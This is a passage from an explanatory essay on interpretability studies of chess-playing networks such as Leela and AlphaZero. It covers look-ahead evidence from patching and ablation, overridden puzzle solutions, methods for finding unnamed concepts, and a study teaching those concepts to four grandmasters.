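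Leela is only a partial substitute for AlphaZero. The networks that Hammersborg and Strümke probed shared AlphaZero's design, but the intervention studies use newer Leela networks, which are transformers. Most of these studies use one with 15 layers and roughly 100 million weights, several times as many weights as AlphaZero. It learned from an earlier Leela network's search results rather than from its own self-play. Its input also includes a table of which squares a piece could reach from each square in one move, so people supplied some of the geometry of chess.

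The most important difference is that each layer of AlphaZero's network combines information from neighbouring squares, while a transformer layer can carry information between any two squares in one step. AlphaZero's network can't contain the mechanisms described below because it lacks the transformer components they depend on. The Leela studies can't show whether it does the same job in another way, but they do show what a chess network can learn when trained to predict the results of search.

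### Testing for look-ahead

The AlphaZero team inferred from its mate-threat probe that the network looks at least one move ahead without search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used interventions to test a similar idea in Leela. They ran only its policy head, without search, which still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

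The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of play. They removed the puzzles a weaker Leela network could solve, since those might not need look-ahead, and the ones the main network got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. They called these the first, second and third moves. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about the rook's move to h4.

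To test this by patching, the researchers needed a second version of each position. They made many small random changes, such as removing one piece, and kept those that strongly affected the main network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran the main network on the original position and replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position.

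The researchers measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct first move. Replacing the activations of the third move's destination square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 13%. For comparison, they took the most influential of the 61 squares that had no special role in each puzzle. The average effect there was 0.55, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. Choosing the largest of 61 effects each time favours the other squares in this comparison.

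In the knight puzzle, the square where patching had the largest effect changed from layer to layer. In the early layers it was h6, where the two positions differed. In the middle layers it was h4, where the rook would give mate, and in the late layers it was g6, the destination of the immediate move. This fits the network working out the importance of the future move and then passing the result to the immediate one.

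### A connection between a future move and the present one

Transformers carry information between squares through components called attention heads, and this network has 24 in each layer. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that determines how much information one square receives from the other, so each head has 64 × 64, or 4,096, weights.

Jenner and colleagues patched each head separately, and one in layer 12 had by far the largest average effect. It often passed information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Setting the single weight for this connection to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18% or less. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

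This is strong evidence that the connection matters in some puzzles. In most, though, the effect was below 1.5, so the network must often rely on something else. The researchers also found heads whose connections follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with longer solutions, they blocked the information leaving the third move's destination through the heads for the piece that would land there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect, so the drop wasn't just general damage.

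The third line of evidence was a probe that predicted the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. The probe was slightly more complex than a linear one and used the destination of the first move as a starting point. The patching and ablation results make it much more likely that the future move affected the network's choice, which the probe alone would not have shown.

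The results apply only to difficult puzzles that the network solved. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because it captured a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker when the two squares differed. Jenner and colleagues did not work out the full algorithm or test whether the network compares different lines of play.

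### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves, and sorted the puzzles by which moves landed on the same square. Patching the fifth move's destination had a clear effect in most groups of five-move puzzles. The effect was large when the opponent recaptured on the square where the player had just moved, but close to zero when the opponent's last move went to the square where the player would move next.

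The seventh move seems to be near the limit of how far ahead the network looks. A probe predicted that move's destination better on the trained network than on an untrained one, but its accuracy was still low. The layer-12 head that Jenner and colleagues had found also carried information back from the fifth and seventh moves. It responded to the same patterns of squares whether they came early or late in the line, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism rather than having a separate one for each number of moves.

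Cruz also tested whether the network considers alternatives, using 609 puzzles in which it gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. One would expect this if the future moves of both lines contribute to the choice. The result is hard to attribute to general damage, which would not be expected to favour the other good line in particular.

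Probes found information about the opponent's moves, the second and fourth, but patching the destination squares of those moves had no significant direct effect when they differed from the destinations of the other moves. The network may use this information in a way that patching one square at a time can't detect, or it may not use it in these puzzles at all.

Cruz accepts that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The network might work through the knight sacrifice, the capture and the rook move in order, or it might recognise the whole combination as a familiar pattern. In both cases, information about the rook's destination would affect the first move. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that, in these puzzles, the network's choice depends on representations of specific future moves.

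### Tracing a missed checkmate

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used interventions to study a mistake by a newer Leela network. In their main example, White can checkmate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, but gave 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% to a different queen capture.

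The researchers broke the network's computation into simpler parts, called features, which they trained to reproduce the outputs of its layers. Only a few features are active at any time, and many have a recognisable meaning. One is active on a square when the player's own pawn is there. Another marks squares along a row that an enemy rook defends. The researchers checked selected features against written rules. The pawn feature matched its rule perfectly, but some features for complex tactics matched theirs only about 65–75% of the time.

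They then changed individual features. The mate works because White's bishop protects the queen on h7 and Black's rook doesn't defend that square. When they copied the rook-defence feature onto h7, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. This is good evidence that the network takes into account which squares the rook defends.

Researchers traced the network's mistake to White's own pawn on g2, which seems irrelevant to a mate on h7. Removing the pawn from the board raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but removing the feature that detects it gave almost the same result, 90.6%. Since removing the pawn produces an ordinary chess position, the effect can't be due only to strange activations caused by removing the feature.

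Lin and colleagues suggest that the network overestimates how secure the pawn makes White's position and queen, and so gives the attacking move a lower probability. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the pawn matters. When they directly reduced a feature linked to the queen's protection, the probability of the mating move rose by less than four percentage points, compared with more than 60 for the pawn feature. Most of the pawn's effect must therefore come through something other than the queen-protection feature. The detailed analysis also covers only one position.

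### Correct solutions that the output overrides

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (August 2025, since revised), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek found thousands of related mistakes when they studied the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues. To find out which move the network would choose if its computation stopped early, they took each layer in turn, set the contributions of all later layers to zero, and passed the result through the policy head.

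The moves chosen this way form a rough progression from layer to layer. In one example, the early layers favored captures, layer 9 favored checks, and the final output was the correct knight sacrifice. Playing strength also rose with depth. In a tournament between the layers, the second-to-last layer's moves were rated 1,670, compared with 2,268 for the full network.

In some puzzles, though, the correct move ranked first at a middle or late layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They applied the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, and also required the full network to find the rest of the solution once given the first move. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones.

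The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the correct moves were mostly checks and captures. In 68.3% of cases, the network played a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the puzzles ended in checkmate, and about half of those were mates in two.

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gave a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the network's choice. The network could therefore usually recognise the better position once it had reached it. This doesn't mean that it had that evaluation available when it chose, because the researchers had to play each move and run the network again on the new position, which amounts to a very short search.

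### Whether the network had really solved the puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues looked at the moves chosen by many layers, so a middle layer might have found the right move by luck. A weak player that prefers checks and captures will also sometimes find a winning sacrifice by chance. They therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles.

The results were similar to those for solved puzzles, but the effects were somewhat smaller. The destination of the third move again had an unusually large influence in the middle layers. Removing the single connection in the layer-12 head lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In one mate-in-two puzzle, this cut the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

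A more direct test used puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. In 29.9% of them, the correct move no longer ranked first after the connection was removed, so the network's temporary success depended on information about a future move. In the other 70%, the network may have used different connections or simpler rules. These results support the claim that the network looks ahead in many forgotten puzzles, but they don't show that it calculated the whole solution in all 8,648.

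In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the final layer's attention step, so it was overridden in the last processing step before the output.

### A learned preference for cautious chess

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the cause was a preference for safe play, which here means protecting one's own king and limiting the opponent's threats.

They measured each layer's preferences with Stockfish 8's functions. For a given concept, they calculated how much each legal move would change its value and averaged these changes using the layer's move probabilities:

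Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

Here π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, and c is the value of the concept. Suppose a quiet move improves king safety by 20 points and a sacrifice reduces it by 30 (invented numbers). A layer that gives the quiet move 70% and the sacrifice 30% has a preference of 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5. Reversing the probabilities gives −15. In the real network, early and middle layers favoured aggressive concepts, and the late layers moved towards cautious ones.

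The researchers tested the explanation by steering. They used ordinary positions instead of puzzles to calculate, for each concept, the direction in the activations that would most increase the full network's preference for that concept. They then pushed the activations along this direction or against it. The best result came from a push at the second-to-last layer that reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats.

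This raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4% on a general set of 10,000. Random directions had much less effect. With the setting that worked best on this set, the network solved 519 additional puzzles and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

This is good evidence that excessive caution contributes to the mistakes, but it doesn't show that steering only uncovered solutions the network had already found. With the same steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Steering made the network more aggressive, and the solution to a tactical puzzle is often an aggressive move. The network may have solved some of the recovered puzzles for the same reason.

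The steering direction isn't proof that the network stores "safety" as a concept. The researchers chose the direction because it changes how cautious the output is, and many different computations could contribute to that change. They acknowledge that Stockfish's functions are only stand-ins for whatever the network represents, and that they haven't identified the mechanism.

### Why training leaves the mistake in place

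Wrong training targets probably did not cause these errors. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, which was the most-visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network towards the solution.

A more likely explanation is that caution is right on average. Most moves that give up a queen are bad, and the final layer makes the network much stronger in ordinary games. Puzzles are exceptions, and the forgotten ones probably never occurred in training, so the network applies a preference that works well elsewhere.

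With enough simulations, search finds the right move in many forgotten puzzles, though it needs more simulations than it would with the second-to-last layer's priors. On puzzles that the network already solves, the final layer's priors make the search more efficient. The override therefore hurts the network playing alone more than it hurts the complete program.

Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but ran the causal tests on only one. In the missed mate that Lin and colleagues reported, a different Leela network also gave too much weight to defence, so the pattern is less likely to be limited to one network.

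### What each test allows a reader to conclude

| Test | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations contain information that predicts the concept | Whether the network uses it |
| Behavioural test | The program can handle positions that call for the concept | Whether it relies on the concept, a narrower rule or search |
| Patching | The output depends on information at that place in the network | Exactly what the information is |
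| Ablation | The output depends on the component in the positions tested | Whether the component does the same job elsewhere |
| Steering | A push in this direction changes the output in a particular way | Whether the network normally makes its choice that way |

A negative result is harder to interpret. The Hex program wasted moves because nothing in its training discouraged it. Several parts of a network can also do the same job, so blocking one of them may change little. Lin and colleagues found three features that encode the bishop's control of h7. Blocking the bishop's contribution to all three lowered the probability of the mating move only from 28.8% to 23.4%. Suppressing the features much more strongly lowered it to 0.7%. Someone who ran only the milder test might have concluded that the bishop hardly mattered.

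The stronger push subtracts twice each feature's normal contribution, leaving a negative amount of the feature, a state that real positions may never produce. McGrath and colleagues warned about this problem. Patching can also create an impossible mixture, with one square's activations from a board where a piece is missing and the rest from a board where it is present. Sandmann and colleagues' best push was half as long as a typical activation vector in that layer, a large change, but the network still solved most puzzles afterwards.

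Almost any serious damage to the network will lower the probability it gives to a correct move, so a drop is weak evidence that the network uses a concept unless it is compared with controls, such as interventions on random directions or unrelated squares. Interventions that improve play, or that shift the network's choice to a specific alternative move, are harder to explain as damage.

None of these interventions tested the directions that McGrath and colleagues' probes found in AlphaZero. The best causal evidence comes from Leela and concerns future moves, attacks and defended squares. For a broad concept such as king safety, the AlphaZero probes show only that related information is present in the network.

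## How to look for concepts that people have no name for

Every test so far starts from a concept that somebody has already defined. To fit a probe, researchers need the correct answer for each training position, and they can't supply answers for an idea nobody has had. More probes for human concepts would show more of what AlphaZero has in common with chess players, but they would miss any concepts found only in AlphaZero.

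The results also suggested that the probes missed a lot. Most scores levelled off about halfway through AlphaZero's network, so McGrath and colleagues concluded that understanding the later layers would require new techniques.

### Splitting the activations into patterns

The same team made a first attempt with non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard way of splitting a large table of numbers into a few recurring patterns. It needs no labels. In each layer, it approximates a square's 256 activations, none of which is negative, as a sum of patterns, called factors:

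activations of a square ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + ω₃₆f₃₆

Each factor f is a list of 256 numbers that stays the same for all squares and positions, while the weights ω differ from square to square. None of these numbers can be negative. In a small invented example, each square has three activations and the two factors are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3). A square with activations (4, 2, 6) has a weight of 2 for each factor, and a square with activations (2, 1, 0) has weights of 1 and 0.

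McGrath and colleagues used 10,000 positions to fit 36 factors to each of the 20 layers, 720 in all. The weights for each factor form an 8×8 map that a person can lay over the board and try to interpret. Some maps were easy to read. One factor in the first layer marked diagonal moves of up to three squares towards the upper right of the board, and later layers completed the rest. A factor in layer 3 had larger weights on squares that more of the opponent's pieces could move to, which would help in calculating exchanges. Another seemed to mark good moves for the player, such as capturing an undefended queen.

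The team cautioned that only a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input, could confirm these interpretations. They could not explain most factors in the later layers. They may have used the wrong number of factors, or the activations for a square in a late layer may no longer represent that square, which would make the map misleading. The factors may also represent something too complex to understand without first understanding the earlier layers.

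In a second analysis without labels, the team used 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games to measure how strongly each activation varies with the presence of each piece on each square. One activation belonging to the e4 square responded to enemy pawns in the centre from the first layer to the last. Another responded first to an enemy bishop in the centre, then to an enemy pawn on e4, and finally to a knight on c3 attacking e4. A label that fits an activation in an early layer may therefore be wrong for the same activation in a later layer.

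Neither method was designed to find knowledge that people lack. Factorisation favours patterns that account for much of the activations, such as where the pieces can move. An idea that matters in one position in a thousand hardly affects the total error, even if it decides the game.

### What counts as machine-unique knowledge

Schut and colleagues looked directly for concepts that people have no name for. They write M for what a machine knows and H for what people know, including the abilities that this knowledge makes possible. Machine-unique knowledge is M − H, which is what the machine knows and people don't. A probe for a human concept can only find knowledge in the overlap between M and H.

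A machine could be superhuman because it calculates more, because it uses ideas people already have in new ways, or because it uses ideas nobody has had. Schut and colleagues' definition excludes the first and includes the other two. A familiar kind of sacrifice can therefore qualify if AlphaZero uses it where no grandmaster would consider it.

"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. Like the probing studies, it represents a concept as a direction in a layer's activations. But it looks for what it calls dynamic concepts, which show up over a sequence of moves and explain a plan. Its method also uses the complete AlphaZero program, including search, whereas the probing studies used only the network.

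### Collecting positions and lines of play

The researchers started with two versions of AlphaZero 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger version scores about 61% of the points. They went through AlphaZero's games and kept the positions where the two policy heads favoured different moves.

A preference that appears only late in training is more likely to depend on something complex. But it could also arise by chance, as when separate training runs formed opposite preferences in the Ruy Lopez.

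To remove some of these cases, the researchers next ran AlphaZero's search from each position and took the line of play it chose and one it examined but rejected. They ignored pairs of lines with similar evaluations and visit counts, because AlphaZero might have picked between them more or less at random.

### Finding the vector

The researchers then recorded the network's activations after every move of both lines and looked for a vector that gives the chosen line the higher score throughout. Many vectors would do this, so they took the one with the smallest total size:

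minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + …, such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

- v is the concept vector, with one number for each activation in the layer.
- z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the same for the rejected line.
- T is the length of the lines.

Keeping the total small pushes most of the vector's numbers to zero, as the L1 penalty does to the probes' weights. AlphaZero may also choose a line because it avoids something, such as the loss of a piece. The researchers reverse the inequality for those cases.

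A small case shows how the method works. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and we compare the lines at two points. At the first point, the chosen line's activations exceed the rejected line's by (2, 1), and at the second by (1, −0.5). Suppose also that the chosen line must score higher by a margin of at least 1. The two conditions are then:

2v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1 and v₁ − 0.5v₂ ≥ 1

The answer is v = (1, 0). It gives the chosen line a lead of 2 at the first point and 1 at the second, and its total size is 1. The vector (0.8, −0.4) also meets both conditions, but its total size is 1.2. The first activation is higher in the chosen line at both points, while the second activation is higher at one and lower at the other, so the method drops the second activation.

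The researchers' actual procedure also included rejected lines that branch off from the chosen line later, after one move, two moves, and so on. Each extra line adds inequalities, which rule out more vectors. The researchers hoped this would reduce noise and make it less likely that one vector mixes unrelated ideas.

### A missing condition

This example adds a margin of 1 to the published inequality, which requires only that the chosen line score at least as high as the rejected one. As written, the published version always gives a vector of zeros as the solution, because 0 ≥ 0 holds for every pair of lines and no vector has a smaller total size.

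Schut and colleagues state the inequalities without a margin, fixed length or other condition that would exclude the zero vector. They must have excluded it somehow, because a zero vector would make every chess position an example of the concept, and the later steps could not have worked.

If the procedure used a margin, the margin's size doesn't affect the direction as long as it is the same for every comparison. In the small case, a margin of 2 gives (2, 0), which points in the same direction as (1, 0). Other remedies could lead to other directions. Outsiders can't rerun the procedure to find out which remedy was used, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary.

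Finding a vector that satisfies the inequalities doesn't show that AlphaZero has a concept. The layer has 16,384 activations, and one position supplies far fewer inequalities than that, so some vector will nearly always satisfy them. Schut and colleagues accept that many of their vectors stood for known ideas or applied to only one position, which is why they filtered them twice.

### Whether another network can learn the concept

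For each vector, the researchers searched for more positions where it scored AlphaZero's chosen line at least as high as a rejected one at every step. They call these positions prototypes. If a vector stands for a useful idea, another network should be able to learn the idea from some prototypes and apply it to others. They tested this in four steps:

1. They chose a student, the latest AlphaZero checkpoint whose top move agreed with the full network's in fewer than 20% of the positions.
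2. They split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set.
3. They trained the student on the first set, which pushed its move probabilities towards the full network's.
4. They measured how often the two networks had the same top move on the test set.

For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

Prototypes worked much better. After 50 passes through a small set of them, the student agreed with the full network as often as a checkpoint with 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training did. The student wasn't trained on the test positions, so it can't have memorised the answers.

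This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues give that figure together with the 20% rule for choosing a student, so it may include candidates that had no suitable student as well as ones that a student failed to learn.

Students trained on prototypes did better than students trained on random positions even when both were tested on random positions, so part of the benefit was not specific to the concept. The student in the published example is a checkpoint from 16,000 training steps. In the separate training run that Kramnik examined, the version from that stage evaluated material only crudely. A player that weak has much to learn besides the concept, and well-chosen examples of any kind might help it.

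A stricter test would be to train the student on prototypes of one concept and test it on prototypes of another. If it did just as well, it would have learned to play better chess in general, and there would be little reason to say it had learned a particular concept.

### Whether human games contain it

A teachable concept may already be well known. King safety, for example, would presumably pass the filter for teachability. To look for concepts new to people, the researchers compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games, using the activations that both sets produced in AlphaZero.

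The researchers first measured the rank of each set of vectors, which is the number of independent directions in it. For example, the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have a rank of 2 because the third is the sum of the first two. The researchers treated the rank as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts. They used 17,184 positions for the comparison. Layer 19 in their numbering is the last layer before the two heads.

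| | Input | Layer 19 | Policy layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster games | 730 | 7,857 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 6,771 |
| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games had the higher rank in both layers, by about 5% in layer 19 and 3.5% in the policy layer, so the search for new concepts focused on these two layers.

The second filter uses the same comparison for single vectors. The researchers computed a set of basis vectors for each group of games, which are perpendicular directions that together span the group's activations. They then checked which set reproduces the concept vector more accurately:

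novelty = min |v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ|² − min |v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ|²

- v is the concept vector.
- uᵢʰ and uᵢᵃ are the basis vectors from human games and from AlphaZero's games.
- βᵢ and γᵢ are the weights that reproduce v as closely as possible.
- Both sums run over the same number of basis vectors, k.

Suppose v is (3, 4) and k is 1, with (1, 0) as the human basis vector and (0, 1) as AlphaZero's. The best human approximation is (3, 0), which leaves an error of 4² = 16. AlphaZero's is (0, 4), which leaves an error of 3² = 9. The novelty score is 16 − 9 = 7, and a positive score means AlphaZero's games fit v better.

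Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if the score was positive for every k they tried. They did not set k to each group's full rank, since that would have favoured the group with the higher rank. This second filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

### What the comparison with human games supports

Schut and colleagues describe the difference in rank as evidence that AlphaZero has superhuman knowledge. That goes further than the numbers allow.

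Both groups of games pass through AlphaZero's network, which trained only on its own games. Its later layers may simply make finer distinctions between positions like those common in its training. A network trained on human games might give the opposite result, but that would not show that grandmasters' games contain more chess knowledge than AlphaZero's.

The two groups may also contain different kinds of position. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that AlphaZero's games are longer. They reply that the input rank is almost the same for both groups, and slightly lower for AlphaZero's. But two groups with the same input rank can still differ in ways that raise one group's rank at a later layer.

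For example, suppose the input records only whether each of two pieces is on the board, and a layer copies these two numbers and adds a third that is 1 when both pieces are present. One set of games contains the positions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Another contains those and (1, 1). The input rank is 2 for both sets. In the layer, the first set becomes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so its rank is still 2. The second set also has (1, 1, 1), which raises its rank to 3. The extra direction comes from an unusual combination of pieces and doesn't depend on how well anyone played.

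A small share of unusual positions could produce the published gap in rank. One position can add one direction, so the difference of 412 in layer 19 could come from as few as 412 of the 17,184 positions, or 2.4%. A useful control would measure the rank for games between weak programs, or for random legal moves. If those also gave a higher rank than grandmaster games, a higher rank could not be a sign of superior knowledge.

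The novelty score has the same weakness, and it may also make familiar concepts look new. The concept vectors came from positions in AlphaZero's games, so AlphaZero's basis vectors would probably fit them somewhat better even if the concepts were familiar. Nearly three quarters of the vectors that reached this filter passed it. It would help to know how many vectors for ordinary human concepts, found the same way from the same games, would also pass.

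The score also measures what happens in grandmasters' games, which may not reflect everything grandmasters know. A player may understand an idea well but rarely get the chance to use it.

### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

The surviving concepts have no names, so the only way to judge them is to look at their prototypes. Schut and colleagues discuss one in which White is choosing a ninth move. The grandmaster who saw the position chose 9.Be3, which brings a bishop to a natural square and helps control the centre. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive the bishop away, and the bishop moves to e3. This gives the same position as 9.Be3, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

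The difference matters in the line AlphaZero calculated. Once the bishop is on e3, Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen takes the pawn that recaptured there. Black's remaining knight moves to g4, which opens a line for a black bishop to attack the queen. White ignores the threat and takes the knight with a pawn (13.hxg4). Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop that captured it. By the textbook values, White has given up a queen worth 9 points for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together, and has also won a pawn.

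After the sacrifice, White has no immediate win and continues developing pieces. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. If the pawn were still on h7, the same sacrifice would lose.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess website Lichess, reaches the same verdict on the two versions of the position but explains the grandmaster's choice differently. It argues that strong players often recognize a familiar idea in a position but reject the move because they miss something a few moves later. By this account, the grandmaster already knew the relevant concepts but missed 13.hxg4. The article also gives a more ordinary reason for provoking h6. After 9.Be3, Black can exchange knights on f3, move the other knight to h5 and advance the f-pawn with a good position, but that advance is weaker with the pawn on h6.

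This objection is hard to dismiss. Schut and colleagues say themselves that chess players have always tried to provoke weaknesses, and the surprising part was a sacrifice that depends on exact calculation. The researchers had meant to exclude superiority that comes from computing power alone, but AlphaZero found this line by searching, so the example can't show whether it came from an idea in the network or from a long calculation. One could check whether the policy head already gives 9.Bg5 a high probability before any search, and whether the value head gives White's position after the sacrifice a high value without further search. If both were true, the case for a concept would be stronger.

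### What unites the examples of one concept

The same vector also picked out a position with very different play. White makes a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2, and five moves later offers a pawn with b4, in front of its own king on b1. White then sacrifices a knight, and the line ends 11 moves after the queen move with White better. The grandmaster who studied the position found Qd2 useful because it protects a pawn and keeps an enemy knight out of e4, but called b4 "not natural".

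In both positions White begins with a quiet move that improves a piece and later gives up material for a long-term advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, a description that would fit many good games. They concede that it may not be clear what the two examples have in common, or what makes them a distinct concept for AlphaZero. They describe another concept, behind the queen retreat to c1 discussed earlier, as roughly manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies.

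They then built a graph that links the new vector to vectors for known concepts, based on how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together. The graph linked the new concept to White's space and to recapturing. A low value for space tended to go with the concept, which in turn tended to go with a higher value for space. They interpret this as a plan that gains space where there was little, and suggest that the link to recapturing arises because the plan often wins material back. Both readings are plausible, but many ordinary plans gain space and involve recaptures, so the graph narrows down the concept's meaning only a little.

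The prototypes may share no idea that a person would recognise. A vector with thousands of possible entries can meet the inequalities in two positions for unrelated reasons. The researchers also assume that one linear direction explains each plan, though they accept that a plan may involve several concepts and that some concepts may not be linear. The vectors can still be useful, since a student network learned from their prototypes, and the researchers went on to test whether four grandmasters could too.

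Two further checks, neither of which Schut and colleagues report, would test this more directly. Strong players could try to sort a mixed set of prototypes by concept. If they did no better than chance, the network might still use the groups, but people would struggle to learn them as separate ideas. Researchers could also add a concept's vector to the network's activations, as in the steering experiments on Leela, and see whether the policy head shifts towards the plans that the concept is supposed to explain.

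### Later methods

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) keeps the comparison between a good line and worse ones but changes how it finds the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of features, similar to those that Lin and colleagues used to trace the missed checkmate. Training makes this quantity small:

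|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

Here h is the list of activations, ĥ is the version rebuilt from the features, and fᵢ is the strength of feature i. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. Matrix factorisation also rebuilds activations from shared parts, but it has no term limiting how many parts it uses at once.

Schut and colleagues solve a separate problem for each concept vector, whereas an autoencoder learns one set of features for all positions. Its features are therefore less likely to fit only the position they came from. A person still has to work out what each feature means, which is the difficulty that stopped McGrath and colleagues at the later layers.

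Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, start instead by asking for an explanation in words. Their method, BinProp, has a language model look for properties that appear in one continuation and not in the other. In a 2019 game between Magnus Carlsen and Viswanathan Anand, Anand played d4 where Stockfish preferred c4, and BinProp describes how the two continuations differ. The researchers score an explanation by how well its motif carries over to new positions, which was hard to confirm for the concept behind Bg5.

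Language models got low scores on this measure when asked only to explain a move, often because they relied on superficial features of the board. BinProp nearly tripled their average score and found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi without adjustment. But it explains moves by comparing continuations, so a good explanation doesn't have to match anything the engine computes. It also has to express each motif in existing words. Schut and colleagues argue that any description in ordinary language will resemble concepts people already have, and that a truly new concept may need a new term.

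## How to teach such concepts to people and measure what they learned

A teacher can show examples of a concept even when it has no name and so can't be explained in words. Chess coaches often do this by setting a series of puzzles on one theme, which the student learns by solving them. Schut and colleagues used this method with four grandmasters to test whether people could learn the concepts that had passed the two filters.

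### Four grandmasters and three phases

All four players hold or have held a world championship title. The Lichess article *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had co-written the probing study of AlphaZero, so he already knew the program's play. Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), which includes the study of these four players, puts one player's rating between 2600 and 2700 and the other three between 2700 and 2800. The published scores are anonymous.

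The study had three phases:

1. Each player chose a move in four positions for each of three or four concepts. This gave a baseline score.
2. The players saw the same positions again, now with the lines of play that AlphaZero had calculated.
3. The players chose moves in new positions, again about four for each of the same concepts.

The researchers randomly assigned positions to Phase 1 or Phase 3. The players saw no concept labels, so they had to work out for themselves what the examples had in common. Each player received a different set of concepts because the researchers couldn't tell in advance which ones people would be able to learn and wanted to try as many as possible.

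According to the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the players worked at home and had two hours for each test (Phases 1 and 3) and one hour to study AlphaZero's solutions (Phase 2). Each phase had 12 positions, which allowed ten minutes per test position and five per solution. The players also wrote down their reasoning, and a right move with wrong reasoning counted as wrong.

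### The scores

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

All four players improved. The journal article gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which fits 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15. The thesis gives a Phase 3 score of 44%, which also fits 7 of 16. One of the two versions probably has a misprint, but one puzzle hardly affects the total.

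The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts tested, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. One of the 8 was the concept behind the bishop move 9.Bg5, which prepares a queen sacrifice. The player who studied it solved none of the four positions in Phase 1 and two of the four in Phase 3.

After seeing AlphaZero's line, that grandmaster called 9.Bg5 "clever as it provokes h6", gave the same ordinary reason for provoking h6 as the Lichess article, and added that a pawn on h6 gives White's own pawns something to attack. Schut and colleagues thought the new element was the queen sacrifice, but the published part of the comment doesn't mention it. The player may have learned from the examples a sound reason for the move that any strong player could already have given.

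### A standard error that doesn't fit the counts

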